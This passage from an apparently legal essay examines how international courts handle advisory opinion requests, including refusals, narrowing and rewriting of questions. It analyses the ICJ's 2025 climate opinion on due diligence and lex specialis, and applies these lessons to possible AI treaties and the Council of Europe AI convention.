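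Small states could also try to create a new agency. An international AI organisation would need an agreement with the UN and the General Assembly's permission to ask questions, and a body with two members would hardly qualify. Its questions would also have to fall within the scope of its work, since the Court refused the WHO's request in 1996 on that ground. The founders could copy the island commission's treaty, which tasks that body with helping to define and develop international law on climate change. If an AI organisation had a similar task, its legal questions would arise directly from its work, so the Court would find it harder to rule them outside its scope.

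A more ambitious option is an AI treaty with its own judicial body, modeled on the Seabed Disputes Chamber. The treaty could specify who may request an opinion and on what subjects, which would avoid the doubts that still exist about Article 138. But governments would have to agree on the treaty first, and they took nine years to negotiate the Law of the Sea Convention.

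## How courts decline, narrow or rewrite the question

A body with a clear right to request an advisory opinion may still not get an answer to the question it wrote. The court may lack jurisdiction, the legal power to answer. Even if it has jurisdiction, it has discretion to decline. If it does answer, it can first change the question's meaning.

The International Court of Justice rejected the WHO's nuclear request for lack of jurisdiction, so the judges never had to consider their discretion to decline it. They explained in the climate opinion that this discretion exists to protect the Court's integrity as a judicial body (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). The Court has never used it to refuse a request.

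### The Eastern Carelia refusal

The ICJ's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, refused once to give an advisory opinion. Eastern Carelia, a region bordering Finland, stayed Russian under a 1920 peace treaty, and Soviet Russia issued a declaration about the region's autonomy. Finland considered the declaration a binding promise, while Russia called the region an internal matter. In 1923 the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's forerunner, asked the court whether Russia had an obligation to Finland. Russia, which was not a member of the League, objected to the proceedings and refused to take part.

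The judges declined by seven votes to four. They thought answering would amount to deciding the dispute without Russia's consent. They also doubted they could establish the facts without Russia's help.

The ICJ has treated the 1923 refusal as an exception. In 1950 it answered a question about peace treaties with Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania over those countries' objections, because the question concerned only the procedure for settling the disputes. It added that its replies were its way of taking part in the UN's work and "in principle, should not be refused". By 1956, in its opinion for UNESCO, it had adopted the test it still uses, that only "compelling reasons" can justify a refusal. The ICJ's *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1996) attributes the 1923 decision to "very particular circumstances", including that Russia was neither a member of the League nor a party to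 the Permanent Court's Statute.

Few governments today could object that they never accepted the International Court of Justice's power to give advisory opinions, because almost every state belongs to the UN, whose Charter provides for them. The court made this point in 1975, when Spain objected to a request for an opinion on Western Sahara. But the court also said that lack of consent could be a compelling reason to decline a request if answering it would get around a state's right to keep its disputes out of court.

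The United Kingdom relied on that exception in the Chagos proceedings, arguing that the Assembly's request concealed a dispute with Mauritius over who owned the islands. In 2019 the Court replied that the Assembly had asked about decolonisation, a subject on which the UN had its own responsibilities. That reasoning makes the exception very narrow, because the Assembly can usually point to some UN interest in a serious international problem.

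### The usual objections

Governments that don't want an opinion tend to raise the same objections, most of which came up in the nuclear weapons proceedings. One is that the question is political. The Court replied, as it did in the WHO case, that political aspects do not make a question any less legal. In 1980 it had even said that an organisation may particularly need legal advice when political considerations are prominent.

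The United States also called the nuclear question "vague and abstract". Some states seemed to be objecting that there was no specific dispute, but advisory proceedings don't require one. The International Court of Justice has held since 1948 that it may answer any legal question, "abstract or otherwise". Other states feared that the judges would have to speculate. The Court replied that it did not need to write "scenarios" or evaluate complex information about different types of nuclear weapons.

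In its 1996 Nuclear Weapons opinion, the International Court of Justice could not say whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The Court had warned that agreeing to answer a question did not mean it could answer completely. A requesting body can therefore persuade a court to exercise its discretion to answer and still get no answer on the point it cares about most.

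Opponents also said that an opinion might harm disarmament negotiations. The Court accepted that whatever it said would become a factor in those talks. But states disagreed about whether an opinion would help or hurt, and the judges had no evident criteria for preferring one prediction to another. In practice, a government that objects on this ground would have to prove its prediction about the negotiations.

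Opponents also could not rely on the claim that the General Assembly had no use for an opinion, because the Assembly decides that for itself. Although 43 states had opposed the request, the Court said that it would ignore the distribution of votes and the request's political history. In 2025, however, the judges said that the climate request's broad support underscored members' interest in an answer. They evidently notice how many states support a request, even if that number may not decide whether the Court replies.

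The objection most relevant to a new technology is that the Court would be making law by answering. The judges replied in 1996 that they state existing law, even if they must sometimes specify its scope or "note its general trend". They repeated this in 2025 when a participant raised the objection again. Their answer assumes that relevant rules already exist. If there were none, the Court could say so, but it could not create them.

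Individual judges have been more willing than the Court to refuse. Judge Oda voted alone against answering the General Assembly's question about nuclear weapons. In 2010 the Court agreed to give its opinion on Kosovo by only nine votes to five.

### The question asked and the question answered

The Court has more often controlled a request by changing the question. It claims the power to clarify ambiguous or vague questions and to decide for itself what a question means and covers. The table paraphrases four examples.

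| Request | What the requesting body asked | What the Court answered |
|---|---|---|
| WHO and Egypt, 1980 | Do the notice rules in one clause of a 1951 agreement apply if either side wants to move the WHO's regional office out of Egypt? If so, what do both sides owe each other during the notice period? | Which legal rules govern the conditions and manner of a move? |
| Nuclear weapons, 1996 | Is the threat or use of nuclear weapons permitted in any circumstance? | Is the threat or use of nuclear weapons legal or illegal? |
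| Kosovo, 2010 | Is the declaration of independence by Kosovo's provisional institutions in accordance with international law? | Did any applicable rule of international law prohibit the declaration? |
| Climate change, 2025, second question | What are the legal consequences for states that have caused significant climate harm, with respect to vulnerable states and to present and future generations? | What consequences follow, in general terms, when a state breaches its climate obligations? |

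In the Egyptian case, the Court widened the question. Arab governments wanted the WHO to move its office from Alexandria after Egypt made peace with Israel, and the WHO asked about one clause of its agreement with Egypt. The parties disagreed about whether the clause covered a move at all. A literal "no" would not have told the WHO how to proceed. The Court instead said that the two sides had to consult in good faith and that whichever side wanted the move had to give reasonable notice.

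In the Kosovo opinion, by contrast, the Court gave a narrow answer to a narrow question drafted by Serbia, and the answer helped Serbia's opponent. Serbia had persuaded the General Assembly to ask whether Kosovo's declaration of independence accorded with international law, and the Court found that it had broken no rule. The judges said they had not been asked whether Kosovo was a state, whether its people had a right to secede or whether other countries could lawfully recognise it. They also rejected the question's premise that the declaration came from Kosovo's provisional institutions, whose powers were limited under a UN administration. In their view, the people who issued it had acted as representatives of Kosovo's people outside that framework.

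The Court had also replaced "in accordance with international law" with "not prohibited by it". Judge Simma criticised this because it left no room for conduct that the law neither forbids nor approves. Some states had raised a similar problem about the word "permitted" in the nuclear question. They cited the *Lotus* judgment of 1927, in which the Permanent Court said that restrictions on states' independence cannot be presumed. On that view, a state may do anything the law does not prohibit. The Court avoided the argument in 1996 because the nuclear powers before it accepted, or did not dispute, that international law restricted them. A government seeking a ruling on an AI red line could not count on the same concession, so the choice between "permitted" and "prohibited" could affect the result.

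### Did the Court rewrite the climate question?

The judges said in 2025 that they did not need to reformulate the climate questions, only to interpret them, because participants disagreed about their meaning. *In a general manner* (Papadaki, 2026) traces how that interpretation moved the opinion away from the responsibility of particular groups of states.

The Court first set a very broad scope, covering fossil fuel production as well as consumption, private companies as well as governments, and the whole world. It left aside the date on which each obligation arose, because that would matter mainly when assessing an individual state's responsibility. It then read "legal consequences" as a request for a general outline of the law on state responsibility, which sets out what a state owes after breaking an obligation. It held that vulnerable states are in principle entitled to the same remedies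 as any other injured state. Papadaki also notes that the judges did not include "future generations" among the five expressions they singled out for interpretation in the second question.

Judge Yusuf argued that this amounted to reformulating the question. In his view, the Assembly had asked specifically what follows when the largest emitters fail to protect the climate, and what the states they injure are entitled to. He objected that the Court had instead described climate change as the result of activities by all states, which obscured the historical responsibility of some. *Looking for an African Perspective on the ICJ's Climate Advisory Opinion* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) reports that he called the opinion a "learned scholarly dissertation". He also thought the judges should have considered liability for damage from lawful activities, which they had excluded because they took "legal consequences"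 to mean consequences of a breach.

The wording of the second question gives him some support, since it concerns states that "have caused significant harm" and mentions small island states in particular. Papadaki adds that the origin of the request supports his reading, because the campaign grew out of the concerns of vulnerable countries. Judge Sebutinde made a related complaint that the Court had said too little about the duties of developed states and too much about attribution and causation, which she considered better suited to lawsuits.

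In its defence, the majority argued that an advisory proceeding is the wrong place to decide who is to blame. A finding against one state requires a detailed assessment of its conduct, causation and its share of the damage. The International Court of Justice's own summary, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (2025), adds that the judges did not want to prejudge future claims. Hunter, Salzman and Zaelke (2025), in *Supplement on the Climate Change Advisory Opinions*, describe this as a general feature of advisory opinions, which do not assess whether any one state is responsible for a breach.

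This defence is a convincing reason not to name the United States or China, but it doesn't fully answer Yusuf. The Court could have discussed large historical emitters as a category and left the question of which states belonged to it for later cases. That would have required a threshold for "large" and probably a view on when the relevant duties began. Those issues are difficult, but not obviously beyond a court.

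The opinion's generality may also have made it easier for the judges to agree. UCLouvain's *ICJ, Advisory Opinion of 23 July 2025* reports that it was only the fifth unanimous opinion in the Court's history, though judges attached 12 separate opinions. Judge Tomka complained that "oracular pronouncements" might have helped the Court reach unanimity but left too little reasoning. He cited a brief passage on whether a state still exists after losing its territory to the sea.

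Papadaki is more favourable. She calls the opinion "scaffolding" for later law and notes that the International Law Commission, a UN body that drafts and codifies legal rules, has already used it in work on due diligence and reparations. But she finds that a passage in the due diligence report praises the opinions for clarifying the relevant factors without clearly saying what those factors are. A general answer can help people draft the next set of rules and still leave a government unsure what to do.

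### Regional courts that do refuse

Regional human rights courts have rejected requests more readily than the ICJ. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights rejected its first request under the Oviedo Convention, a treaty on human rights and biomedicine. A bioethics committee had asked which "protective conditions" states must provide when they treat people with mental disorders without their consent. The judges accepted that the treaty gave them an advisory role but held that these questions fell outside it. The treaty deliberately left the details of those protections to states, and the court could not specify them through abstract interpretation. The court also wanted to avoid prejudging questions that patients might later raise in complaints.

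In 2017, the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights rejected a request from SERAP, a Nigerian non-governmental organisation, for an opinion on whether systematic poverty violated the African human rights charter. African organisations may request opinions only if the African Union recognises them. SERAP had observer status with the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, but the judges held that recognition by one of the Union's bodies was not recognition by the Union itself. The court accepted a request from the Pan African Lawyers Union because that group has a cooperation agreement with the African Union. The group's later request, on climate, was still pending in August 2026, according to Hunter and colleagues.

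The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has refused to give advisory opinions even when it had jurisdiction. In 1991 Costa Rica asked whether a draft law on criminal appeals complied with the American Convention on Human Rights. The court declined because complaints against Costa Rica about the right to appeal were already pending before the Inter-American Commission, and the judges feared that an opinion would decide them indirectly. In 2009 the court declined a question about corporal punishment of children because its earlier decisions already provided the answer. In 2018 it refused to advise on the impeachment of elected presidents, partly because it might later have to judge such a case.

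Regional courts also decide complaints that individuals bring against governments, so an early advisory opinion could settle a victim's case before the victim had been heard. This gives them a reason for caution that the ICJ, which hears no such complaints, mostly lacks. A regional court may therefore be less willing to give an opinion on an AI surveillance system, for example, once complaints about that system are on their way to it.

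### Wording a question that will survive

Courts are most likely to answer a question as written if it asks about existing obligations. The ICJ wrote in 2025 that it cannot "anticipate the law before the legislator has laid it down". "What must states do under international law to prevent this harm?" is therefore safer than "What limits should states adopt?" The European refusal suggests that a request should also not ask judges to draft detailed safeguards if a treaty has deliberately left that choice to governments.

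Naming the relevant treaties and customary duties also helps, provided the list stays open. The climate request listed ten treaties, rights and principles to which the judges should have "particular regard", but it also covered obligations "under international law" without qualification. The Court read this as allowing it to consider all of international law, and then selected the most directly relevant rules. The WHO's question concerned a single clause, which gave the judges much less law to consider, and they replaced the question.

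Asking the Court to blame a particular state is riskier, but it has sometimes worked. In 2004 the judges answered a question that named Israel and found that its construction of the wall in occupied Palestinian territory was unlawful. They stressed the UN's long-standing responsibility for the question of Palestine and had detailed UN reports on the wall. A request to decide which government is responsible for a particular AI incident would have no comparable history of UN involvement. The Court might decline it as a disguised lawsuit. Judging by its record, though, the Court would more probably accept the request but answer a general question about all states' duties instead.

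## The 2025 climate opinion: turning a general duty into specific steps

The General Assembly's first question to the Court was what states are obliged to do about climate change. The Court based its answer on several bodies of law, chiefly the climate treaties and customary international law.

The judges had specific treaty terms to interpret. Under the Paris Agreement, each member must prepare a national plan for cutting emissions and make it more demanding every five years. The judges rejected some governments' argument that they alone decided what went into these plans. They held that each plan must reflect the state's highest possible ambition, and that all the plans together must be capable of limiting warming to 1.5°C. A state breaches the treaty if it prepares no plan. Once it has one, it must make its best efforts to carry it out, but missing a target is not automatically a breach.

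Customary law also binds states outside the treaties. In *The ICJ’s application of customary international law to climate change mitigation*, Mayer (2026) points out that this matters especially because the United States has decided to leave the Paris Agreement again. But the customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment includes no national plans, deadlines or temperature goal, so the judges had to work out what it requires a government to do.

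### From a risk to a duty

The duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm, so a state must act even before any damage occurs. The judges assess the risk by combining how probable or foreseeable the harm is with how severe it would be, and they include effects that may appear only in the distant future.

This settled an old doubt about whether a state that fails to take precautions breaks a substantive rule even if no harm follows. Jutta Brunnée explains in *The Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States in Respect of Climate Change* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025) that two earlier judgments, on pulp mills beside a shared river and on works along the border between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, had seemed to require actual harm. The Court has now said that a failure to act can be a wrongful act "whether the act causes harm or not".

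Some governments replied that the duty covers only direct cross-border harm, such as fumes from one country's smelter, and not climate change, which results from emissions everywhere. The judges concluded that the duty extends to global problems. They relied on the court's 1996 nuclear weapons opinion, which said that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states and of "areas beyond national control".

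The judges also held that a risk can come from the cumulative effect of many states' and companies' acts, even if it is difficult to identify any one state's share. A government must therefore consider how a planned activity would add to the effects of others. An activity that is insignificant by itself can still trigger the duty, so a government can't escape it by arguing that its own emissions are small.

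Courts normally decide what due diligence requires by looking at one state's circumstances. In the climate opinion, the judges thought they could set a general standard because the risk was universal, urgent and "indisputably established". They called the standard stringent and said it required heightened vigilance from every state, though not the same measures from each.

### The elements of due diligence

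The Court expects a diligent state to use all means reasonably available to it. Foster, in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, counts seven elements in the Court's account of this standard.

The judges adopted the law of the sea tribunal's list of required measures, which covers laws, administrative procedures and enforcement, and added that climate rules must aim at "deep, rapid, and sustained" cuts in emissions. The rules must cover both public and private operators, and the state must monitor whether they work. Measures to adapt to climate change, such as flood defences, also help meet the duty because they reduce the risk of harm.

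**Scientific and technological information.** States must actively look for the information they need to assess a risk. Strong evidence that serious harm is highly probable raises the standard that every state must meet. But a state that lacks the resources to obtain the science or act on it may not be in breach if it fails to take preventive measures. The Court expects states to use readily available technologies that address the risk, and to be cautious with any that create risks of their own.

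**International rules and standards** include non-binding ones, such as recommended technical norms and some decisions made at conferences of climate treaty members. A court may therefore use a text that a government never agreed to be bound by as evidence of what a diligent state would do.

Under the precautionary approach, scientific uncertainty does not justify delay. A state that disregards "plausible indications of potential risks" fails to exercise due diligence. The judges took this test from the 2011 opinion on seabed mining.

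In the pulp mill case, the Court said that a state was not diligent if it failed to assess the environmental impact of a project that might seriously harm its neighbour. In 2025 it treated this as one instance of a wider duty to assess environmental risks. Customary law does not specify what an assessment must contain, so states decide this in their own legislation. For greenhouse gases, the judges accepted that one general procedure might cover many kinds of activity, but they still wanted individual assessments of particularly significant projects.

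Those individual assessments may have to include a project's downstream effects. Judges Bhandari and Cleveland took this to mean that a government deciding on an oil field must count the emissions from burning the oil, observing that "fossil fuels are produced in order to be burned". Foster finds it less clear what the general procedures should cover. They might apply to a decision to reopen bidding for oil exploration across a country, or to a much broader range of policies.

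**Notification and consultation.** A government must notify and consult other states in good faith when a planned activity risks significant harm and consultation is needed to determine how to prevent it. The Court considered this particularly important for activities that significantly affect collective climate efforts, and gave the example of policy changes on exploiting resources linked to emissions.

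As in the tribunal's opinion, richer states must do more, and every state must do what it can. Limited resources do not excuse undue delay. Because national circumstances vary among both developed and developing countries, and a state's obligations grow as it becomes richer, the judges did not simply divide states into those two groups.

The judges recognised a customary duty to cooperate alongside the duty of prevention. States must make good-faith efforts to find suitable forms of collective action, though they need not sign a treaty. On climate, they must cooperate to achieve concrete emission targets or a method for working out each state's contribution.

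A state that fully complies with the climate treaties probably complies with most of its customary duties too, although the Court left room for exceptions. A state outside the treaties may also comply if it cooperates in an equivalent way. If it doesn't cooperate in this way, the state has "the full burden" of showing that its policies meet the customary standard. Foster wonders whether this reverses the usual burden of proof, under which the complaining state must prove its case.

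### Why governments answer for private companies

Some governments argued that international law does not treat a private company's emissions as acts of the state. The judges said this question did not arise because a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate, such as not passing the laws needed to limit emissions from companies under its jurisdiction. In *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, Foster (2025) calls the duty to regulate private actors the opinion's "golden thread" because it also appears in the Court's findings on the Paris Agreement and human rights.

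The judges said that a state's failure to take appropriate action to protect the climate may be a wrongful act, including through fossil fuel production and consumption, exploration licences and subsidies. Licences and subsidies connect a government to the harm more directly than production and consumption do, because officials grant them.

The Court did not say that every licence or subsidy is illegal. Mayer notes that no treaty prohibits these activities and that states do not generally behave as if producing fossil fuels were unlawful. He reads the passage as adding one factor to an overall assessment of a state's climate policy. That seems right, since the Court defined the wrongful act as the breach of an obligation, not the emission. A government that licensed a coal mine under a strict, well-enforced plan to cut emissions would have a better defence than one that licensed the same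 mine without a plan.

Judges Bhandari and Cleveland wanted the Court to go further. They found it "unimaginable" that states could meet their duty without rapidly reducing and then phasing out fossil fuel production. Mayer accepts that climate policy has to deal with fossil fuels, but points out that about a third of the world's emissions come from other sources, including farming, deforestation and waste.

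### Attribution, causation and remedies

In this area of law, attribution means connecting an act or omission to a state. Some participants thought this nearly impossible for climate change because so many states contribute to it and so many suffer from it. The Court replied that scientists can calculate each state's total contribution, past and present. An injured state can bring a claim against any one state that has broken its obligations, without pursuing the others. The Court cited its 2022 judgment on the reparations Uganda owed to the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where it had said that courts may divide responsibility when several actors cause an injury.

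A state can be in breach even if nobody proves that it caused damage. Causation matters only when an injured state seeks reparation, which requires showing "a sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and its loss. The Court rejected both the argument from some governments that this was impossible for climate change and the argument from others that courts should presume the link.

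The court divided the question of causation into two parts. A claimant must show that climate change contributed to a particular event or trend, such as a flood or a drought, which science can often establish. The claimant must also show how far a particular state or group of states caused the resulting damage, which a court has to determine case by case. The second part is much harder, and the judges conceded that the causal link is more tenuous than for local pollution.

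If a court found a breach, several consequences could follow:

- The state would still have to perform the obligation. A court could order it to replace an inadequate Paris plan, for example.
- It would have to stop the wrongful conduct if it was continuing, which might mean revoking laws or administrative decisions. In some cases it would also have to promise not to repeat the breach.
- It would owe reparation for damage it had caused. This could include rebuilding infrastructure, restoring ecosystems, paying compensation or apologising. If the exact loss was uncertain, a court could exceptionally award a lump sum.

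The Court held that climate obligations are *erga omnes*, meaning that a state owes them to the whole international community. Any state, even one that has suffered no particular injury, may therefore demand that another stop breaching the customary duty, but an uninjured state may not claim reparation for itself. According to Brunnée, this was the first time the Court had recognised *erga omnes* duties for harm to the environment beyond national borders.

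### What the Court left open

The judges made no finding against any state because they left individual states' responsibility to future lawsuits. They also set no emission limit for any state. Judge Nolte said in a separate declaration that courts could not derive fixed amounts from the general customary duty alone, because this would require them "to engage in climate policy".

National courts have sometimes been bolder. In 2019, the Dutch Supreme Court required the government to cut emissions by 25 per cent from their 1990 level by 2020. Mayer reports that few courts have followed it, mostly because they thought such targets exceeded their role or their ability to weigh climate policy against other priorities. In *International Advisory Proceedings on Climate Change*, written before the Court gave its opinion, Mayer correctly predicted that judges would find it difficult to determine how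 states should share the burden of cutting emissions.

To apply the duty without an emission limit, he would again have courts weigh signs of diligence together: whether the state has a long-term strategy and interim targets, whether its policies match them, and whether it assesses the impact of major projects. Repeated failures would create a presumption of breach, which the state could try to rebut. The European Court of Human Rights did something similar in 2024, when it found a violation based on several critical gaps in Switzerland's climate policy.

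This method would expose a government that has done almost nothing. It works less well for one that has the right laws and targets but may be cutting emissions too slowly. Mayer acknowledges that courts would still have to decide which signs to use and how much weight to give each.

### Did the judges prove the customary rule?

Customary law rests on what states do and what they accept as law, but the Court did not survey either before it applied the duty of prevention to the climate. Mayer describes its method as deduction. The Court took broad obligations from earlier cases, observed that the climate system is part of the environment, and concluded that the duty covers it. Markus Gehring writes in Verfassungsblog's *When Custom Binds All States* (2025) that many earlier ICJ rulings carefully examined state practice, while this one merely referred to the Court's own case law to show that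 the rule exists.

Mayer's and Gehring's descriptions support a serious criticism, though neither makes it. Mayer complains that the duty's content remains unclear, and Gehring welcomes the opinion. In the key sentence from 1996, the Court stated the obligation without surveying state practice, so in 2025 it was citing its own assertion as authority. If that is enough, judges could gradually bind states to rules that states never made. State practice is also a problem for the Court, since governments have licensed and subsidised fossil fuels for generations without treating this as potentially unlawful.

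The stringent standard has a similar weakness. The judges cited the law of the sea tribunal for it, but that tribunal was interpreting a treaty. *The ICJ’s Opinion on Climate Change*, a commentary from the American Society of International Law, says the Court "pushed the boundaries of international law on many points". That is hard to reconcile with the judges' claim that they only state existing law.

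The Court's defenders can reply that it applied an established rule to new facts. States at the hearings generally agreed that the duty exists, and most thought it covered climate change. Courts do not need new state practice for every new pollutant. Gehring says the Court clarified existing custom. Brunnée similarly sees the opinion as confirming and refining a rule that already protected areas beyond national control, although she notes that the Court's earlier judgments on it all concerned harm across a border.

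The reply is convincing on whether the duty exists and reaches the atmosphere, but weaker on the details. A government might accept that it must not let its industries seriously damage the world outside its territory, yet still ask what practice shows that it should consult other states before changing its oil policy. The Court mentioned state practice only briefly for the duty to cooperate. A few paragraphs of evidence on prevention would have made the opinion harder to attack.

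### Which elements extend beyond the environment

The legal authorities behind each element, some of which have nothing to do with pollution, show how much of the Court's reasoning a lawyer could use for another hazardous technology, such as AI.

| Element | Authority the Court cited | Does it depend on the environment? |
|---|---|---|
| Not knowingly letting one's territory harm other states | *Corfu Channel* (1949), on mines that damaged British warships in Albanian waters | No |
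| Using all means reasonably available | A 2007 judgment on Serbia's failure to prevent genocide in Bosnia | No, but that case concerned a duty in a treaty |
| Answering for a failure to control private people | A 1980 judgment on the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, and the pulp mill case | No |
| Expecting more from states with greater capacity | The International Law Commission's 2001 draft articles on hazardous activities | Partly; the emphasis on past emissions is specific to climate change |
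| Assessing risks beforehand | The pulp mill and Costa Rica–Nicaragua cases | In these cases, yes |
| Taking precautions despite uncertainty | The 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment and the seabed mining opinion | In these texts, yes |
| Notifying and consulting other states | The Costa Rica–Nicaragua cases | In these cases, yes |

The last three may still apply more widely. The commission's draft articles call for risk assessment, notification and consultation for hazardous activities generally, and they cover harm to people and property as well as to the environment. But they apply only to harm that crosses a border through an activity's physical consequences, and states have never turned them into a treaty. In *Corfu Channel*, the Court also held that Albania should have warned approaching ships about the mines, so a duty to notify can arise without any threat to the environment.

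A court can use the Bosnia judgment to measure a state's effort once a duty to prevent something exists, but the judgment does not establish a customary duty to prevent every kind of serious harm. In 2025 the judges consistently described the duty they were applying as a duty to prevent environmental harm. Their finding that any state may complain of a breach is tied even more closely to the environment, because they based it on a common interest in protecting shared parts of it, such as the atmosphere and the high seas.

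## Whether a treaty on one technology displaces general obligations

An AI treaty might ban only some systems. A state that permits a harmful system outside the ban would probably argue that the treaty is the only international law on the subject, so the general duty to prevent significant harm no longer applies. Several states made a similar argument about greenhouse gases before the law of the sea tribunal and the International Court of Justice. They relied on *lex specialis*, the principle that a specific rule prevails over a general one on the same matter.

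### When a specific rule prevails

The International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006) explains that lawyers give priority to specific rules because they often take better account of the situation and better reflect what states intended. States may also replace most general rules by agreement. The exceptions include peremptory rules, such as the ban on genocide, which no treaty can set aside. The 42 conclusions come from a study group and are not binding, but the United Nations reported that the full commission took note of them and commended them. The Court relied on one of them in its climate opinion.

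Under the Court's test, one rule displaces another on the same subject only if the two are actually inconsistent or there is a discernible intention that one should exclude the other. The Court took this test from the commission's commentary on state responsibility.

Two rules conflict if they require incompatible decisions. A treaty that requires a yearly safety inspection doesn't conflict with a general duty that sometimes calls for monthly ones, because a state that inspects every month satisfies both. A treaty that forbade more than one inspection a year would conflict with that duty.

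Judges can also use a specific rule to interpret a general one. If a general duty calls for "reasonable" inspections, the treaty's yearly schedule is evidence of what is reasonable, and both rules apply together. Even when a specific rule prevails, the International Law Commission says the general rule remains valid and applies in full to any situation the specific rule doesn't provide for.

### The right to life in war

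In the 1996 nuclear weapons proceedings, some states argued that using these weapons would violate the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits arbitrary killing. The Court agreed that the right to life continues in wartime, but it used international humanitarian law, as the *lex specialis* (the more specific law), to decide which killings are arbitrary. Under this approach, a soldier who lawfully shoots an enemy combatant does not violate the right to life, while one who deliberately shoots a civilian does.

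Some readers took this to mean that humanitarian law overrides human rights in war. The passage partly supports them, because the judges said that only the law of armed conflict could settle whether a killing was arbitrary. Kiani (2025), in *From ‘Nuclear Weapons’ to ‘Climate Change’*, argues that the Court's later decisions support the opposite view. In its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall, the Court said that some rights may fall under both bodies of law. In 2005 it found that Uganda had breached both in the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

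In the 1996 opinion, general rules also influenced a specific one. Some states argued that environmental treaties made any use of nuclear weapons unlawful. Others replied that these treaties did not mention nuclear war, and that reading a ban into them would damage confidence in international negotiations. The judges held that the treaties did not take away a state's right to defend itself, but said states must consider environmental damage when deciding whether an attack is necessary and proportionate.

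Treaties specifically about nuclear weapons did not displace the general law. The International Court of Justice held unanimously that any use of these weapons would have to comply with humanitarian law as well as with those treaties.

### The Paris Agreement and the law of the sea

In the tribunal's 2024 proceedings, some governments argued that a state that complied with the Paris Agreement had met its duty to prevent marine pollution from greenhouse gases. They said judges should not read the Law of the Sea Convention as requiring more than governments had agreed to in climate negotiations.

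ITLOS (2024) rejected the argument that the Paris Agreement displaces the general obligations in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, reasoning that the two treaties are separate agreements with separate obligations. The judges still used the Paris Agreement to help interpret the Convention.

The tribunal added that even if the Paris Agreement had some element of *lex specialis*, states would have to apply it without frustrating the Convention's goal of protecting the sea. A government would therefore not win simply by showing that its preferred treaty was more specific. But the tribunal gave little reasoning for this, and did not say what would happen if the same states had clearly agreed to replace the older obligation.

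### The emitters' argument in 2025

The Cambridge International Law Journal lists the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Germany among the major polluters that made the *lex specialis* argument to the International Court of Justice. Kiani adds China, the United Kingdom and the Nordic countries. If the argument had succeeded, more demanding duties under other treaties and customary law would not have applied to climate change, according to the legal website Just Security.

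Their case rested on how governments had reached the climate treaties. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission targets for only some, mostly richer, states. The Paris Agreement brought in nearly every state but let each one choose its own target. Some governments might never have joined without that freedom. If judges then derive a stricter duty from custom, the treaty keeps its wide participation, but the limits that states bargained for protect them from very little.

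Judges also see only the legal text, while negotiators had to settle money, technology, development and emissions together. Saudi Arabia warned that a ruling altering this arrangement would undermine the framework for "negotiation, co-operation and consent". Governments might be less willing to compromise on the next treaty if they expected a court to change the agreed terms. The argument is serious and would be at least as strong for AI, where a few states have most of the leading developers and could refuse to join a treaty.

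The Court nevertheless found no actual inconsistency between the climate treaties and other rules. It also found no intention to exclude those rules, since the preambles of two of the treaties refer to them. According to the United Nations text of the opinion, careful negotiation of the treaties does not by itself show such an intention, because the governments knew what other law existed and could have excluded it.

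This answers the legal argument better than the political one. A treaty may be silent because governments could not agree on whether other duties would continue, and a court can hardly treat that disagreement as an agreement to end them. But governments that want a treaty to limit their duties now have a reason to demand that it expressly exclude other duties. That may make negotiations harder, because other governments will see exactly what they are giving up.

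A government that fully complies with the climate treaties still gets some protection, because the Court treats that compliance as a sign that the government has also complied with customary international law.

### Rules about consequences

The Court also had to decide whether the climate treaties replaced the ordinary rules on what a state owes after a breach. A treaty can leave a general duty in place and still change the consequences of breaking it, so the judges treated this as a separate issue.

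Some governments pointed to the Paris Agreement's procedures for loss and damage and for compliance. The judges replied that the loss and damage procedure promotes cooperation and does not deal with liability, and that the compliance procedure works through a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" committee that cannot settle disputes or order remedies. They saw no sign in either procedure that states intended to exclude the ordinary rules. Several states had also declared, when they joined the climate treaties, that those rules would continue to apply.

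Governments came close to writing an exclusion when they adopted the Paris Agreement. They stated in an accompanying decision that its article on loss and damage provides no basis for liability or compensation. The Court interpreted this as ruling out compensation claims based on that article, but not claims based on other law. A case about AI could likewise depend on whether the treaty's wording is "this article creates no liability" or "no state shall be liable."

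### A disagreement about what the Court rejected

Judges Charlesworth, Brant, Cleveland and Aurescu said in a joint declaration that the Court had unequivocally rejected the claim that the climate treaties are *lex specialis*. Kiani disagrees, arguing that the Court rejected only the idea that the treaties exclude other law. In his view, they are still *lex specialis* in the sense that they help judges interpret general duties.

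The opinion supports him in part, because it recognises both functions of the principle. But the judges later said they had concluded that the treaties' obligations "do not constitute *lex specialis*" in relation to other rules. He and the judges disagree mostly about the label, since both accept that the treaties help determine what the general duties require.

Kiani also questions whether the treaties are as compatible with other law as the Court suggested. He cites *Eco Oro v. Colombia*, in which an investment tribunal found that Colombia had breached its trade agreement with Canada. The tribunal held that the agreement's exception for environmental measures did not remove the duty to pay compensation. Kiani sees this as potentially inconsistent with Colombia's climate obligations. Under the Court's test there may be no inconsistency, because a state can restrict a mine and also compensate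 its owner. Having to pay could still discourage a government from acting. An AI developer with investment treaty protection might bring a similar claim if a state shut down its data centre.

In *Reading International Law Harmoniously*, Foster expects the opinion to leave much less room for *lex specialis* arguments about climate. A court would probably apply the same test to an AI treaty, but the result would depend on the treaty's wording.

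### Applying the test to AI instruments

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence cannot displace an existing obligation until it enters into force, and even then it binds only its parties. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened the convention for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed on the first day. To enter into force, it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. It was not in force by the end of 2025, though later ratifications may have changed that.

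The convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that those activities comply with applicable international law. The convention doesn't cover national defence. It also doesn't cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

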